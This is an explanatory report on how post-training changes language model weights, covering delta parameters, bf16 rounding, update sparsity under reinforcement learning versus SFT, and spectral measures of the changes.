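# What post-training changes in a model's weights

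## What delta parameters are

Delta parameters are the result of subtracting a neural network's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards. The result, called the delta, has the same shape as either set of weights. "Post-training" covers all training after pretraining, and "fine-tuning" means any one run of it. For large language models, the starting point is usually a pretrained base model, which can continue a text but has had little practice in answering questions. Fine-tuning may turn it into an assistant, a reasoning model or a specialist in a field such as programming. Researchers measure deltas, compress them, delete parts of them, enlarge them and add them together, partly to save storage and partly to find out what the extra training did.

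### Weight matrices

Most of a language model's weights are in weight matrices, which are tables of numbers. The model represents each token (a word or part of one) as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each matrix turns one vector into another. To compute each number in the output vector, the model multiplies each entry in the corresponding row of the matrix by the matching entry of the input vector and adds up the products.

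Other operations come between the matrix multiplications, and some of them are non-linear. Without the non-linear ones, the whole series could be replaced by a single matrix multiplication. Still, *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) notes that most of the parameters are used in the linear operations, both in the feed-forward layers and in the attention layers that pass information between tokens. In a model with 7 billion parameters, one matrix can have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 17 million entries.

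### From base model to assistant

Pretraining sets the weights by having the model predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text. The resulting model is fluent but not especially helpful. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a search heading and facts about calendar years. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model built on that base, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

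A common recipe, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) sets out for the open OLMo models, gets from the one to the other in three stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective of pretraining but applies it to prompts paired with example answers.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and makes the chosen one more likely relative to the other. It needs no separate model to score answers.
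- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model write its own answers. A program checks each one, for instance by comparing the final number in a maths problem with the known solution, and training makes the answers that pass more likely.

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which trains a model to maximise v(x, y) − β·KL. Here v is the reward for answer y to prompt x, KL measures how far the model's predictions have drifted from those of a fixed reference model, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalised. Because the penalty applies to predictions, it doesn't directly limit how far the weights can move.

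The Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI are useful for studying these stages one at a time, because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) released checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from every stage. The Think branch goes through SFT, DPO and RLVR in order, while the RL-Zero branch applies RLVR directly to the pretrained base. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the family's energy use, the Instruct branch starts from the Think branch's SFT checkpoint and then goes through its own SFT, DPO and RLVR.

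The delta of Olmo 3 Instruct depends on which checkpoint it is measured from. The delta from the pretrained model includes the changes from two rounds of SFT and everything after them, while the delta from the DPO checkpoint includes only those from RLVR. This report therefore uses "base model" to mean whichever checkpoint the training under study started from. The deltas of the stages along one branch add up exactly to the total delta.

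Other developers use different recipes. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports using reinforcement learning against a learned reward model, where many others use DPO. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two RLVR runs, each started from its own SFT checkpoint with no preference stage in between. A finding about post-training deltas from one recipe may therefore not hold for another.

### The definition

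For a single weight matrix, the delta is

ΔW = W_post − W_base,

with the subtraction done entry by entry. The delta of a whole model is the collection of these differences over all its parameters.

Take a small layer that receives four numbers and returns two. Suppose that fine-tuning changed its matrix by these amounts, in thousandths:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
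| Output 1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Output 2 | 1 | −3 | 2 | 2 |

The 3 in the corner means that one weight rose by 0.003, say from 0.020 to 0.023. Now let the input be (1, −1, 1, −1). The first row adds 3 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 8 to the layer's output and the second adds 1 + 3 + 2 − 2 = 4. Whatever the layer returned on this input before fine-tuning, it now returns that plus (8, 4), still in thousandths. In general

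W_post x = W_base x + ΔW x,

a split into a base part and a delta part that Yu and colleagues write out term by term.

The base and fine-tuned models run the same computation with different weights, so any difference in their outputs on the same input must come from the delta. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the effects of post-training as "fully reflected" in the delta parameters. Adding the delta to the base restores the fine-tuned model, and compression methods depend on this. *D-QRELO* (2026), for example, proposes keeping one full base model and a compressed delta for each fine-tuned version. If each delta shrinks to a sixteenth of its size, the base and ten deltas take up the space of about 1.6 full models, compared with ten if each fine-tuned model is stored in full.

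A delta has its effect only on top of its own base, and the same numbers added to a different model of the same shape would do something else. It contains both the changes the developers wanted and any that training made by accident, with nothing to distinguish them. The split above is exact for one matrix and one input, but the layers' contributions don't simply add up across the network, because a change in one matrix's output passes through a non-linear step and alters the input to the next matrix.

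### Why single entries mean little

Each entry in a delta acts only through a sum, and many different tables give the same sum. For example, the rows (2, −2, 2, −2) and (1, −1, 1, −1) also add (8, 4) on the input (1, −1, 1, −1). The two deltas differ on other inputs. On (1, 1, 1, 1), the original adds (2, 2) and the substitute adds nothing. A delta's effect depends on how its entries combine over the inputs that actually reach the layer, so the 3 in the example is not necessarily the most important change in its row.

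*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) tests how much the combination matters. It takes deltas from released models and randomizes the signs of their entries, keeping each entry's size and position. It then estimates how strongly a small step along each version changes the model's next-token predictions. The real SFT deltas had about 3 times the effect of their scrambled counterparts. For DPO deltas, the average ratio was about 1,700, so the sizes of the entries account for only a small part of a DPO delta's effect.

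Individual signs in the delta can be wrong with little effect on performance, provided that the sum over very many entries stays near its old value. Tang and colleagues multiplied a random share of the entries by a negative number, which flips their signs, and enlarged the remaining entries by exactly enough to keep the average multiplier at 1. The edited model still performed about as well as the original. Under fully random signs, the average multiplier is 0 and the contributions cancel. Tang and colleagues similarly conclude that the collective behaviour of the delta matters more than the direction of any single change.

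### Operations on a delta

Pruning a delta means setting some of its entries to zero, which returns those weights to their base values. The share of entries set to zero is the drop rate, p. Dropping four of the eight entries in the example gives p = 0.5. The best-known method, DARE, drops entries at random and scales up the rest.

Quantising a delta means storing each entry in a few bits. In the extreme case, each entry is stored as one bit for its sign, and a single magnitude is stored for the whole matrix. The base model keeps its full precision, unlike in the more familiar practice of quantising an entire model.

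The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that it uses. The example has rank 2, since neither row is a multiple of the other. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices ordered by size, and it splits the example like this:

| | Delta | First piece | Second piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | (3, −1, 2, −2) | (2, −2, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 0, −2) |
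| Output 2 | (1, −3, 2, 2) | (2, −2, 2, 0) | (−1, −1, 0, 2) |

The sizes of the pieces, about 4.9 and 3.5 thousandths here, are the singular values. A weight matrix's principal directions are the ones that belong to its largest singular values. Truncating a delta means keeping only the first few pieces. LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources, instead limits each matrix's delta to a low rank from the start.

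One can also scale a delta by using W_base + αΔW as the weights. An α of 0 gives the base model, and an α of 1 gives the fine-tuned model. Extrapolation uses an α above 1. In the example, α = 1.5 means adding (12, 6) to the base weights instead of (8, 4). Merging combines the deltas of several models that share a base.

### How bf16 storage hides small changes

Developers store most language models in bfloat16, or bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps between two and three significant decimal digits. It holds a sign, a power of two, and seven bits that mark a position between that power and the next. There are thus 128 equal steps from each power of two to the one above, and the steps are wider where the numbers are larger. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, give the spacing near a weight w as

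2^(⌊log₂|w|⌋ − 7),

where the half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Near 0.02 this comes to about 0.00012, and near 0.0005 to about 0.000004. When the computer rounds to the nearest available value, a change of less than half a spacing disappears. Adding 0.00005 to a stored weight near 0.02 leaves it exactly where it was. The same 0.00005 added to a weight near 0.0005 moves it by about 13 steps.

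As a rule of thumb, *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, puts the threshold between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, the changes in the example are well above this threshold, but the change from a single training step is often below it. A typical learning rate in RLVR is 0.000001, and the usual optimiser, Adam, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. A weight near 0.02 would then need about 60 steps in the same direction before its stored value changed.

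Whether those steps have any effect depends on the training set-up. Many systems keep a second, 32-bit copy of the weights (the master copy), apply the updates to it, and round it to bf16 whenever the model runs. Small changes then build up in the master copy until they change the rounded value. Training that uses bf16 alone has no such copy, so small changes can't build up, and *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes them as permanently lost.

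Tiny weight changes can together have a large effect on a model's behaviour, even when they are too fine for bf16. On 64 logic puzzles, Gao and Gao took a single optimiser step at a learning rate of 0.000001 and ran the model with its weights in 32 bits. Accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.84, while the copy rounded to bf16 stayed at 0.19 through three such steps. This is one small experiment, and a jump that large in one step may be peculiar to the task.

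A model with a master copy therefore has two deltas, one between the 32-bit weights and one between the bf16 weights. Outsiders usually get only the bf16 delta. A zero in that delta may mean that training never updated the weight, or that the updates were too small to reach the next bf16 value. Update sparsity, the share of weights whose stored value is the same before and after training, includes both cases. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) identifies unchanged weights using a tolerance that scales with bf16 spacing, since a fixed tolerance would treat large and small weights differently.

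### What each kind of evidence can show

The simplest way to study a delta is to measure it. A researcher with two checkpoints can count the entries that changed, add up the sizes of the changes and compare their directions with those of the base weights, all without running the model. These measurements are a poor guide to what the change does. The DPO deltas with scrambled signs, for example, were the same size as the real ones but had a tiny fraction of the effect.

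Editing experiments alter the delta and then run the model to show which updates can be removed. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, distinguishes reversion, which returns chosen weights to their base values and keeps the rest of the fine-tune, from retention, which keeps the updates to the chosen weights and returns all other weights to their base values. If a model still works after a reversion, it did not need the removed updates, given the ones that remained. The removed updates may still have had an effect, though. For example, either half of a delta might be enough to produce a skill, so removing one half would do no harm but removing both would destroy the skill.

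Restricted training limits the form of the delta in advance, for example to a low rank, and then fine-tunes as usual. If the model learns the task, a delta of that form is sufficient, though ordinary fine-tuning may still produce a quite different one. Mathematical analysis helps with both restricted training and editing because it can give conditions under which an altered delta should produce nearly the same outputs, but those conditions need to be checked against real models.

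Finding out what a change does requires testing the model's behaviour with and without it. Editing and restricted training also rely on such tests, and conclusions from them apply only to the behaviours tested. For example, a model with most of its delta removed may solve school mathematics problems as well as before but comply with harmful requests it used to refuse, which a mathematics test would not reveal.

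## How many weights post-training changes, and by how much

### The size of the changes

Yu and colleagues measured the deltas of models from 2023, most of them fine-tuned from Llama 2. In the 13-billion-parameter models, SFT usually changed a weight by less than 0.002. Continued pretraining, which trains a base model further on a large body of text, can change a weight by around 0.03.

The programming model WizardCoder-Python-13B is Code Llama after SFT, and Code Llama is Llama 2 after continued pretraining on another 500 billion tokens of code-related data. WizardCoder's weights usually differ from Code Llama's by at most 0.0002, but they often differ from Llama 2's by more than 0.01, which is at least 50 times as much. Almost all of the distance from Llama 2 therefore comes from the continued pretraining.

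These changes are easier to judge relative to the size of the weights. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* reports a median weight between 0.010 and 0.018 in five models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. For a weight of 0.01, a change of 0.002 is 20% and a change of 0.0002 is 2%. The comparison is rough because Llama 2 is not one of the five models.

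For reinforcement learning on newer models, the training settings give an approximate upper limit on how far a weight can move, since Adam changes a weight by about the learning rate at each update. *The Path Not Taken* describes an RLVR run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 300 steps, four updates per step and a learning rate of 0.000001. Even if all 1,200 updates pushed a weight in the same direction, it would move by only about 0.0012. In practice many updates cancel, so the weight moves less.

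Measurements of released models also suggest that post-training changes weights very little. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DPO moved only 4.8% of the weights of Tülu 3 70B by more than 0.00001. The share was 14% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained base.

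### Counting the unchanged weights

Mukherjee and colleagues compared public checkpoints from before and after training, covering ten models and seven algorithms. They count all seven algorithms as reinforcement learning, but only PPO, GRPO and PRIME train on answers that the model writes during the run. The other four (DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO) are preference methods that use a fixed dataset. All the checkpoints were in bf16, and the researchers treated two weights as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001.

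By this count, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights in the main comparison kept their values through reinforcement learning or preference training. After SFT, only 6 to 15% did. The paper's appendix reports a lower figure for preference training, 53.2%, in an ORPO model.

The changes were spread across the layers. Nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of unchanged entries, although the small layer-normalisation weights hardly changed. The changed entries were also spread widely enough within each matrix for the deltas to have almost full rank.

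Mukherjee and colleagues also looked for conditions that affect how many weights change. Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping, which are meant to keep training from moving the model too far, made almost no difference: 68.8% of weights stayed the same without them and 69.8% with them. In a PRIME run, the share of unchanged weights fell at first and then levelled off near 80%. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86.0% of weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps.

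The training data mattered much more. SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own successful answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on data unlike what the model being trained would have written left only about 7% unchanged. The algorithm alone therefore doesn't explain the gap between reinforcement learning and SFT. However, some of these comparisons use public checkpoints with different training recipes, so other settings may also contribute.

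### Retraining only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether training only the fifth of the weights that a full run changes would work as well as training them all. They first ran DPO and PRIME as usual and marked the weights that ended at a different value. They then repeated each run from the same starting model, with the same data, settings and number of updates, but froze the unmarked weights.

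| Test | All weights trained | Only the marked weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, average of five reasoning benchmarks | 40.3 | 41.9 |
| PRIME, all of MATH500 | 69.8 | 72.2 |
| PRIME, hardest problems in MATH500 | 40.3 | 45.5 |

MATH500 has 500 problems, so the overall gain for PRIME is 12 more correct answers. That is too few to conclude that the restricted run was better, but it clearly wasn't much worse.

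The marked weights were therefore enough to learn these tasks, but other sets of weights might also have been enough. *The Path Not Taken* reports a test of randomly chosen weights in a different model, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training a random 74% of the weights in its linear layers gave an average score of 55.3 on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.4 for training all of them. This left far more weights free to change than the restricted runs did, so it doesn't show how well training a random fifth would work.

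Mukherjee and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the restricted run ends with nearly the same weights as the full run. With the usual tolerance of 0.00001, the two models agreed on 94.0% of their weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. With a tolerance of 0.0001, they were "100% identical".

Much of this agreement comes from the design of the experiment. The researchers froze the weights that had ended the full run at their starting values, so those weights match automatically. In Tülu 3 8B, DPO left 81.4% of weights unchanged at a tolerance of 0.00001, so the model agreed with the finished one on that share before DPO began. If the experimental run was similar, retraining raised the agreement by 12.6 percentage points out of a possible 18.6, or about two thirds. The same calculation for PRIME, using the 77.0% of weights unchanged in its released model, gives 59%. Agreement on most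 of the retrained weights is still a real result, but a more modest one than the overall figures of 94.0% and 90.5% suggest.

The result at 0.0001 needs the same check, since the untrained model might pass that test too. The paper's table of unchanged weights stops at a tolerance of 0.00001, so it doesn't settle the question. It does show that a looser tolerance can greatly increase the share of weights counted as unchanged, from 73.1% at 0.000001 to 96.0% at 0.00001 for a 7-billion-parameter Eurus model trained with KTO.

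The learning rate also suggests that the untrained model would come close to passing. Both experiments used a peak rate of 0.0000005, at which it takes about 200 updates in the same direction to move a weight by 0.0001. Some large weights might still fail, because neighbouring bf16 values above about 0.016 are more than 0.0001 apart, so any stored change would exceed the tolerance. But without a score for the untrained model, "100% identical" is weak evidence that the restricted run reproduced the full one.

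### How a fixed tolerance misleads

Because bf16 values are further apart for larger weights, a tolerance of 0.00001 is stricter for large weights than for small ones. Near 0.02, even the smallest possible move counts as a change. Near 0.001, the spacing is about 0.000008, so a weight can move to the next value without counting as changed. A weight of 0.0001 can move by about 20 bf16 values, a tenth of its size, and still count as unchanged.

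Under the relative tolerance in *The Path Not Taken*, two weights w and w′ count as equal if

|w′ − w| ≤ 0.001 × max(|w|, |w′|).

Different bf16 values of ordinary size are always more than 0.39% apart, so two weights can pass this test only if their stored values are identical. The paper also points out that a fixed tolerance can count too many changes. For example, 1024.001 and 1024.002 differ by more than 0.00001, but bf16 would store both as 1024. The earlier study compared checkpoints that were already in bf16, where this can't happen, so its fixed tolerance could only overstate the number of unchanged weights.

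The size of the error can be estimated from the results that Mukherjee and colleagues report for a much tighter tolerance of 0.00000001, which is close to an exact comparison for bf16 weights:

| Model after training | Method | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
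| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | SimPO | 76.4% | 71.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | SimPO | 89.1% | 59.4% |

The looser tolerance makes almost no difference for DeepSeekMath but adds 30 points for Mistral. It also makes Mistral appear to have changed less than Llama, the other SimPO model, when it actually changed more. A weight can change by less than 0.00001 only if it is smaller than about 0.002, so Mistral probably has many weights that small. Across all the models with figures for the tighter tolerance, the range is 50 to 88%.

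*The Path Not Taken* applies its relative test to newer models and finds 36 to 92% of weights unchanged after RLVR, compared with 0.6 to 18.8% after SFT. The gap between the two kinds of training is therefore still large with an exact count. In the Klear-Reasoner 8B model, for instance, SFT left 0.6% of the weights unchanged, and the GRPO stage that followed left 69.5% unchanged. The lowest RLVR figures, 36 and 38%, come from two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with unusually long training on several subjects. Three other runs from the same starting point left 45 to 54% unchanged.

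### Two explanations

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that most weights take no part in training. They report that in a PRIME run, 72% of the weights were never updated, 8% received updates that cancelled out, and 20% ended at new values. They describe this in terms of gradients, which the optimiser uses to work out how to move each weight. But their analysis compared saved checkpoints, which don't show updates too small for bf16 to record, so a weight that appears unchanged may still have had a nonzero gradient.

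The alternative is that training moves nearly all weights and rounding conceals most of the movement. The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| | Few weights receive a gradient | Rounding conceals small changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Mostly zero | Mostly non-zero |
| Weights in 32-bit format | Mostly unchanged | Nearly all changed |
| Effect of a higher learning rate | Little difference | Far fewer unchanged weights |
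| Effect of a coarser format | Little difference | More unchanged weights |

The evidence supports the rounding explanation on all four points. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* measured updates in five models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, during GRPO training on mathematics problems. At each step, about 99% of the gradients were non-zero, but about 99% of the bf16 weights did not change.

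The paper also shows that the size of the weights nearly predicts this result. At the learning rate in these runs, 0.000003, most single updates should be too small to change the stored value of a weight larger than about 0.00077. In the five models, between 94.8% and 97.6% of the weights are larger than that. The observed share of unchanged weights is somewhat higher, partly because successive gradients often point in opposite directions, which makes the updates smaller.

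A direct comparison of number formats comes from Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, with GRPO and recorded how many weights changed in each format at an average update:

| Format | Weights changed |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.5% |
| FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than bf16 | 2.4% |
| bf16 | 0.61% |
| FP8, an 8-bit format | 0.066% |

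The training is the same in every row. Almost all the weights changed in 32-bit, and fewer changed in coarser formats. Four other reinforcement learning set-ups showed nearly the same difference between 32-bit and bf16.

There is less evidence about the effect of the learning rate over a whole run. *The Path Not Taken* reports that a higher rate made most of the sparsity disappear but gives no figures. It also cites a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that sparsity mostly disappears with 32-bit storage, without any improvement in task performance. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained directly in bf16, without a 32-bit master copy, need higher learning rates to make up for updates lost to rounding.

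Learning rates also help explain why reinforcement learning changes fewer stored weights than SFT. Developers usually choose lower rates for reinforcement learning because large updates can make it unstable. In the GRPO experiments on mathematics problems, rates above about 0.000005 destabilised training, so such runs have to use rates at which most single updates are too small to change a weight stored in bf16.

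The sparse deltas of released models are still real, since a model that runs in bf16 uses only its stored weights. But they don't show that training left the other weights alone.

### What rounding leaves unexplained

Rounding explains the results of single updates better than those of whole runs. With a 32-bit master copy, small updates in the same direction add up. At a learning rate of 0.000001, 3,000 updates of that size would move a weight of 0.01 past nearly 50 bf16 values. Yet one run of more than 3,000 steps in *The Path Not Taken* left 38% of weights unchanged. The updates to those weights must have been much smaller than the learning rate or have largely cancelled out.

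*The Path Not Taken* therefore argues that precision is only part of the explanation. It proposes in its "Three-Gate Theory" that the structure of the base model steers reinforcement learning towards certain weights. Rounding then removes the small changes to other weights, which makes the preference look like sparsity.

Rounding alone also doesn't explain why the training data has such a strong effect. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a model needs little adjustment when it trains on answers it already considers likely. But Adam divides by the recent size of the gradients, so small gradients alone don't produce small updates. Whether the gradients keep pointing the same way matters more. Training on a model's own answers may produce less consistent gradients, which would cancel more, but these experiments did not measure that.

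Different runs also tend to change the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B twice with DPO, changing only the random seed. Of the weights that changed in one run, 60.5% also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. The overlap was still above chance when the seed, data and algorithm all differed. PRIME changed 59.1% of the weights that DPO changed, compared with 23.0% expected by chance, and DPO changed 33.2% of the weights that PRIME changed, compared with 12.9% expected by chance.

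The chance figures assume that every weight is equally likely to change, which is not true in bf16. Small weights need a smaller update to reach a new stored value, and two runs from the same base start with the same small weights. *The Path Not Taken* confirms that low-magnitude weights are over-represented among those that RLVR changes. Some of the overlap between runs is therefore due to bf16 rounding alone. A better baseline would compare weights of similar size, and any overlap above that baseline would be stronger evidence that training tends to change particular weights regardless of their size.

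### Sending only the changed weights

Reinforcement learning systems often train a model on one group of machines and generate its answers on another. The second group needs the updated weights after every update or every few updates, and sending a full copy each time is slow. Since most bf16 values stay the same from one update to the next, several systems now send only the values that changed and their positions.

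*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* introduces one such system, PULSE. In training runs over the public internet with 7-billion-parameter models, it sent about 108 megabytes per update, compared with 14 gigabytes for a full copy. The receiving machines got exactly the same bf16 weights as a full copy would have given them.

Hu and colleagues tested the approach on larger models and list Composer2 as another system that uses it. In four models with 8 to 671 billion parameters, about 98% or more of the bf16 weights stayed the same at each update. Over 500 steps with the 30-billion-parameter model, the rewards were nearly the same as in a run that sent all the weights.

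The system has to look for changes one weight at a time, because skipping unchanged matrices would save very little. About 94% of the parameter arrays contained at least one changed weight at a typical update. The model's "experts" are separate blocks, only a few of which process any given token, yet just 0.46% of their matrices had no changes over ten updates.

By the tenth update, about three quarters of the positions that changed had already changed in an earlier update. If each update had changed a random 0.6% of the weights, the figure would have been about 6%. Repeated changes in small weights would produce this pattern, as would weights moving back and forth across a rounding boundary. Changes too small to alter a weight's bf16 value accumulate in the master copy on the training machines, and the system sends the new value if they add up to enough to alter it.

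## Which directions in weight space the changes take

Two deltas of the same size can affect a matrix very differently. One might strengthen the input directions that the matrix already amplifies most, while the other might redirect inputs that the matrix previously mapped close to zero. Researchers distinguish these cases by comparing the delta with the base matrix, mainly through singular value decomposition.

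### Sparse deltas with nearly full rank

The deltas from reinforcement learning have almost full rank even though many of their entries are zero. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the rank of each matrix's delta as a percentage of the maximum possible. The average was 99.8% for DPO in Tülu 3 8B, 99.5% for PRIME in a Eurus model, 99.4% for GRPO in DeepSeekMath 7B and 99.2% for KTO in a Llama 3 model.

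A sparse matrix can have full rank if its non-zero entries are spread out. Suppose training changed only the diagonal of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. Only 0.02% of the weights would change, but each row's change would be in a different column, so no row of the delta would be a combination of the others and the delta would have rank 4,096. A delta has low rank only if all its rows are combinations of a few patterns, which is rarely true when the changes are scattered.

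Rank also counts every direction equally, however small its singular value. Even if a delta had low rank in 32 bits, rounding each weight separately to bf16 would add small components in many other directions and raise the rank. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found full-rank deltas with every algorithm they compared, including SFT, so full rank does not distinguish reinforcement learning.

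The stable rank is more informative than the rank because it takes the sizes of the singular values into account. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The small example delta at the start of this report has squared singular values of 24 and 12, so its stable rank is 36/24 = 1.5, although its rank is 2. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the stable rank rose during SFT and fell during RLVR. An RLVR delta can therefore have nearly full rank while much of its size lies in a few directions.

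### Spectral drift and principal angles

A matrix with two inputs and two outputs turns the unit circle of inputs into an ellipse of outputs. The half-lengths of the ellipse's axes are the singular values, and the axes point along the output singular directions. The input singular directions are the directions of the inputs that land on those axes. Training can stretch or shrink the axes, turn the ellipse, or change which inputs land on its axes.

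Spectral drift measures the stretching and shrinking. With the singular values of each matrix listed from largest to smallest, it is

drift = ‖σ(W_post) − σ(W_base)‖ / ‖σ(W_base)‖,

where the double bars mean the length of the list as a vector. A drift of 0.001 means that the singular values have moved by about 0.1% overall.

Principal angles measure the turning. To compare the k leading output directions before and after training, put them in the columns of two matrices, U_base and U_post. The angles are given by

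cos θᵢ = σᵢ(U_baseᵀ U_post),

where σᵢ is the i-th singular value of the product. The same formula applies to the input directions. For k = 1, the result is simply the angle between the two long axes. For larger k, it shows how far the whole space spanned by the leading directions has tilted. In three dimensions, two leading directions span a plane. If both turn within that plane, the principal angles stay at zero, but if the plane tilts by 10 degrees, the largest angle is 10 degrees.

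### RLVR turns the leading directions less than SFT

*The Path Not Taken* applied these measures to models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. After RLVR, the singular values were nearly identical to those of the base model, and the leading directions had barely turned. SFT changed the singular values more and turned the leading directions much further. Checkpoints trained as agents and two Llama 3 models trained with the preference methods DPO and SimPO were similar to the RLVR models on these measures.

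Shen and colleagues repeated the measurements on Qwen3-8B. They added on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and a stronger model guides it on every token:

| | SFT | On-policy distillation | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal angles in a representative layer | Above 10° | About 1° | Below 0.5° |
| Spectral drift | About 0.001 | About 0.0001 | About 0.00001 |

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) also reports smaller angles and less drift for reinforcement learning than for SFT across several models.

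Much of this gap may reflect the size of the deltas. A standard theorem limits the drift to at most the size of the delta divided by the size of the base matrix, so a tiny delta can't produce a large drift, whatever its direction. SFT deltas are usually much larger than RLVR deltas. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) compared the two stages in pipelines that run SFT and then reinforcement learning, and found that the reinforcement learning delta was only 0.004 to 0.17 times as large as the total. To show that RLVR tends to take gentler directions, a study would need to compare deltas of equal size.

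*The Path Not Taken* comes closer to a fair comparison with its pair of 14-billion-parameter models, which were trained in separate SFT and reinforcement learning runs and reached similar mathematics scores. The difference in angles remained, so how much the models learned doesn't fully explain it. But Qi and colleagues, who studied models from the same release, describe the two deltas as nearly identical in direction and size.

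The conflict may come from the choice of base checkpoint. *The Path Not Taken* lists the pretrained Qwen3-14B-Base as the starting point, whereas Qi and colleagues list Qwen3-14B, which Qwen had already post-trained. Measuring from the wrong checkpoint would add the same large difference to both deltas and make them look alike.

### Does SFT distort the spectrum?

Qi and colleagues also seem to contradict the claim that SFT distorts the singular values. Across 29 training stages, including 11 of SFT, the singular values before and after each stage had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9999. The SFT model that changed most in their study, Klear-Reasoner 8B, is one in which *The Path Not Taken* found pronounced drift.

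The two results are compatible because the measures differ. Cosine similarity compares only the proportions among the singular values, so doubling all of them would leave it at 1 but produce a drift of 100%. It is also insensitive to small changes. The Klear-Reasoner model's average similarity of 0.99993 corresponds to a drift of at least about 1%, which is more than Shen and colleagues found for SFT. On a stricter test by Qi and colleagues, this model's singular values moved by up to 8.6% of the largest one. For reinforcement learning or preference training that followed SFT, the figure was below 0.04%.

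Uniform scaling is in fact one of the patterns that He and Cao (2025), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, found in instruction-tuned and distilled models. Nearly all the main singular values grew or shrank by a similar factor. The input and output singular directions also turned together, by nearly the same rotation Q. They summarise the change as

W_post ≈ (U_base Q)(αΣ_base)(V_base Q)ᵀ,

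where Σ_base holds the base singular values and α is the common factor. They report the same two patterns for reinforcement learning.

Small changes to a matrix tend to produce the shared rotation, whether or not they come from training. If two singular values are almost equal, the ellipse is almost a circle, and a tiny change to the matrix can turn the ellipse's long axis a long way. The inputs that land on that axis turn with it, while the matrix as a whole hardly changes. Large matrices have many singular values that are close together.

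For the same reason, matching individual directions by their place in the order is risky. *ISO* (2026) matches them this way and reports mild rotation under RLVR but angles close to 90 degrees for many directions under SFT. As the paper notes, unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly at right angles, so the matching may have failed. Comparing the whole subspaces spanned by the leading k directions avoids much of this problem if there is a clear gap between the k-th singular value and the next.

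### Where in the matrix the changes fall

*The Path Not Taken* also compares which weights change across five runs that start from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but use different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, it computes the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of weights that changed in both divided by the number that changed in at least one. In the matrices of one layer, the average overlap was between 0.55 and 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance.

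That is a moderate effect. If each of two runs changes 60% of the weights, a Jaccard overlap of 0.58 means that both change the same 44% or so of all weights, compared with 36% by chance. Like the earlier chance figures, this one doesn't account for the size of the weights. But the changes form clear bands along the rows of the query, key and value matrices, which attention uses to compare tokens and collect information from them, and along the columns of the matrix that produces the attention output. The bands appeared early in training and stayed in place as more weights changed. Llama and Mistral models had similar bands.

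To relate these positions to the leading directions, the paper rebuilds each base matrix from only its largest SVD components. It calls the entries with the largest values in this simplified version the principal weights. RLVR changed fewer of them than chance would predict, while small weights changed more often. Shen and colleagues found the same in Qwen3-8B, where the smallest 30% of weights accounted for 73% of the changes under RLVR but only 32% under SFT. Given the total share of weights that changed, RLVR changed about two thirds of the small weights and a tenth of the others.

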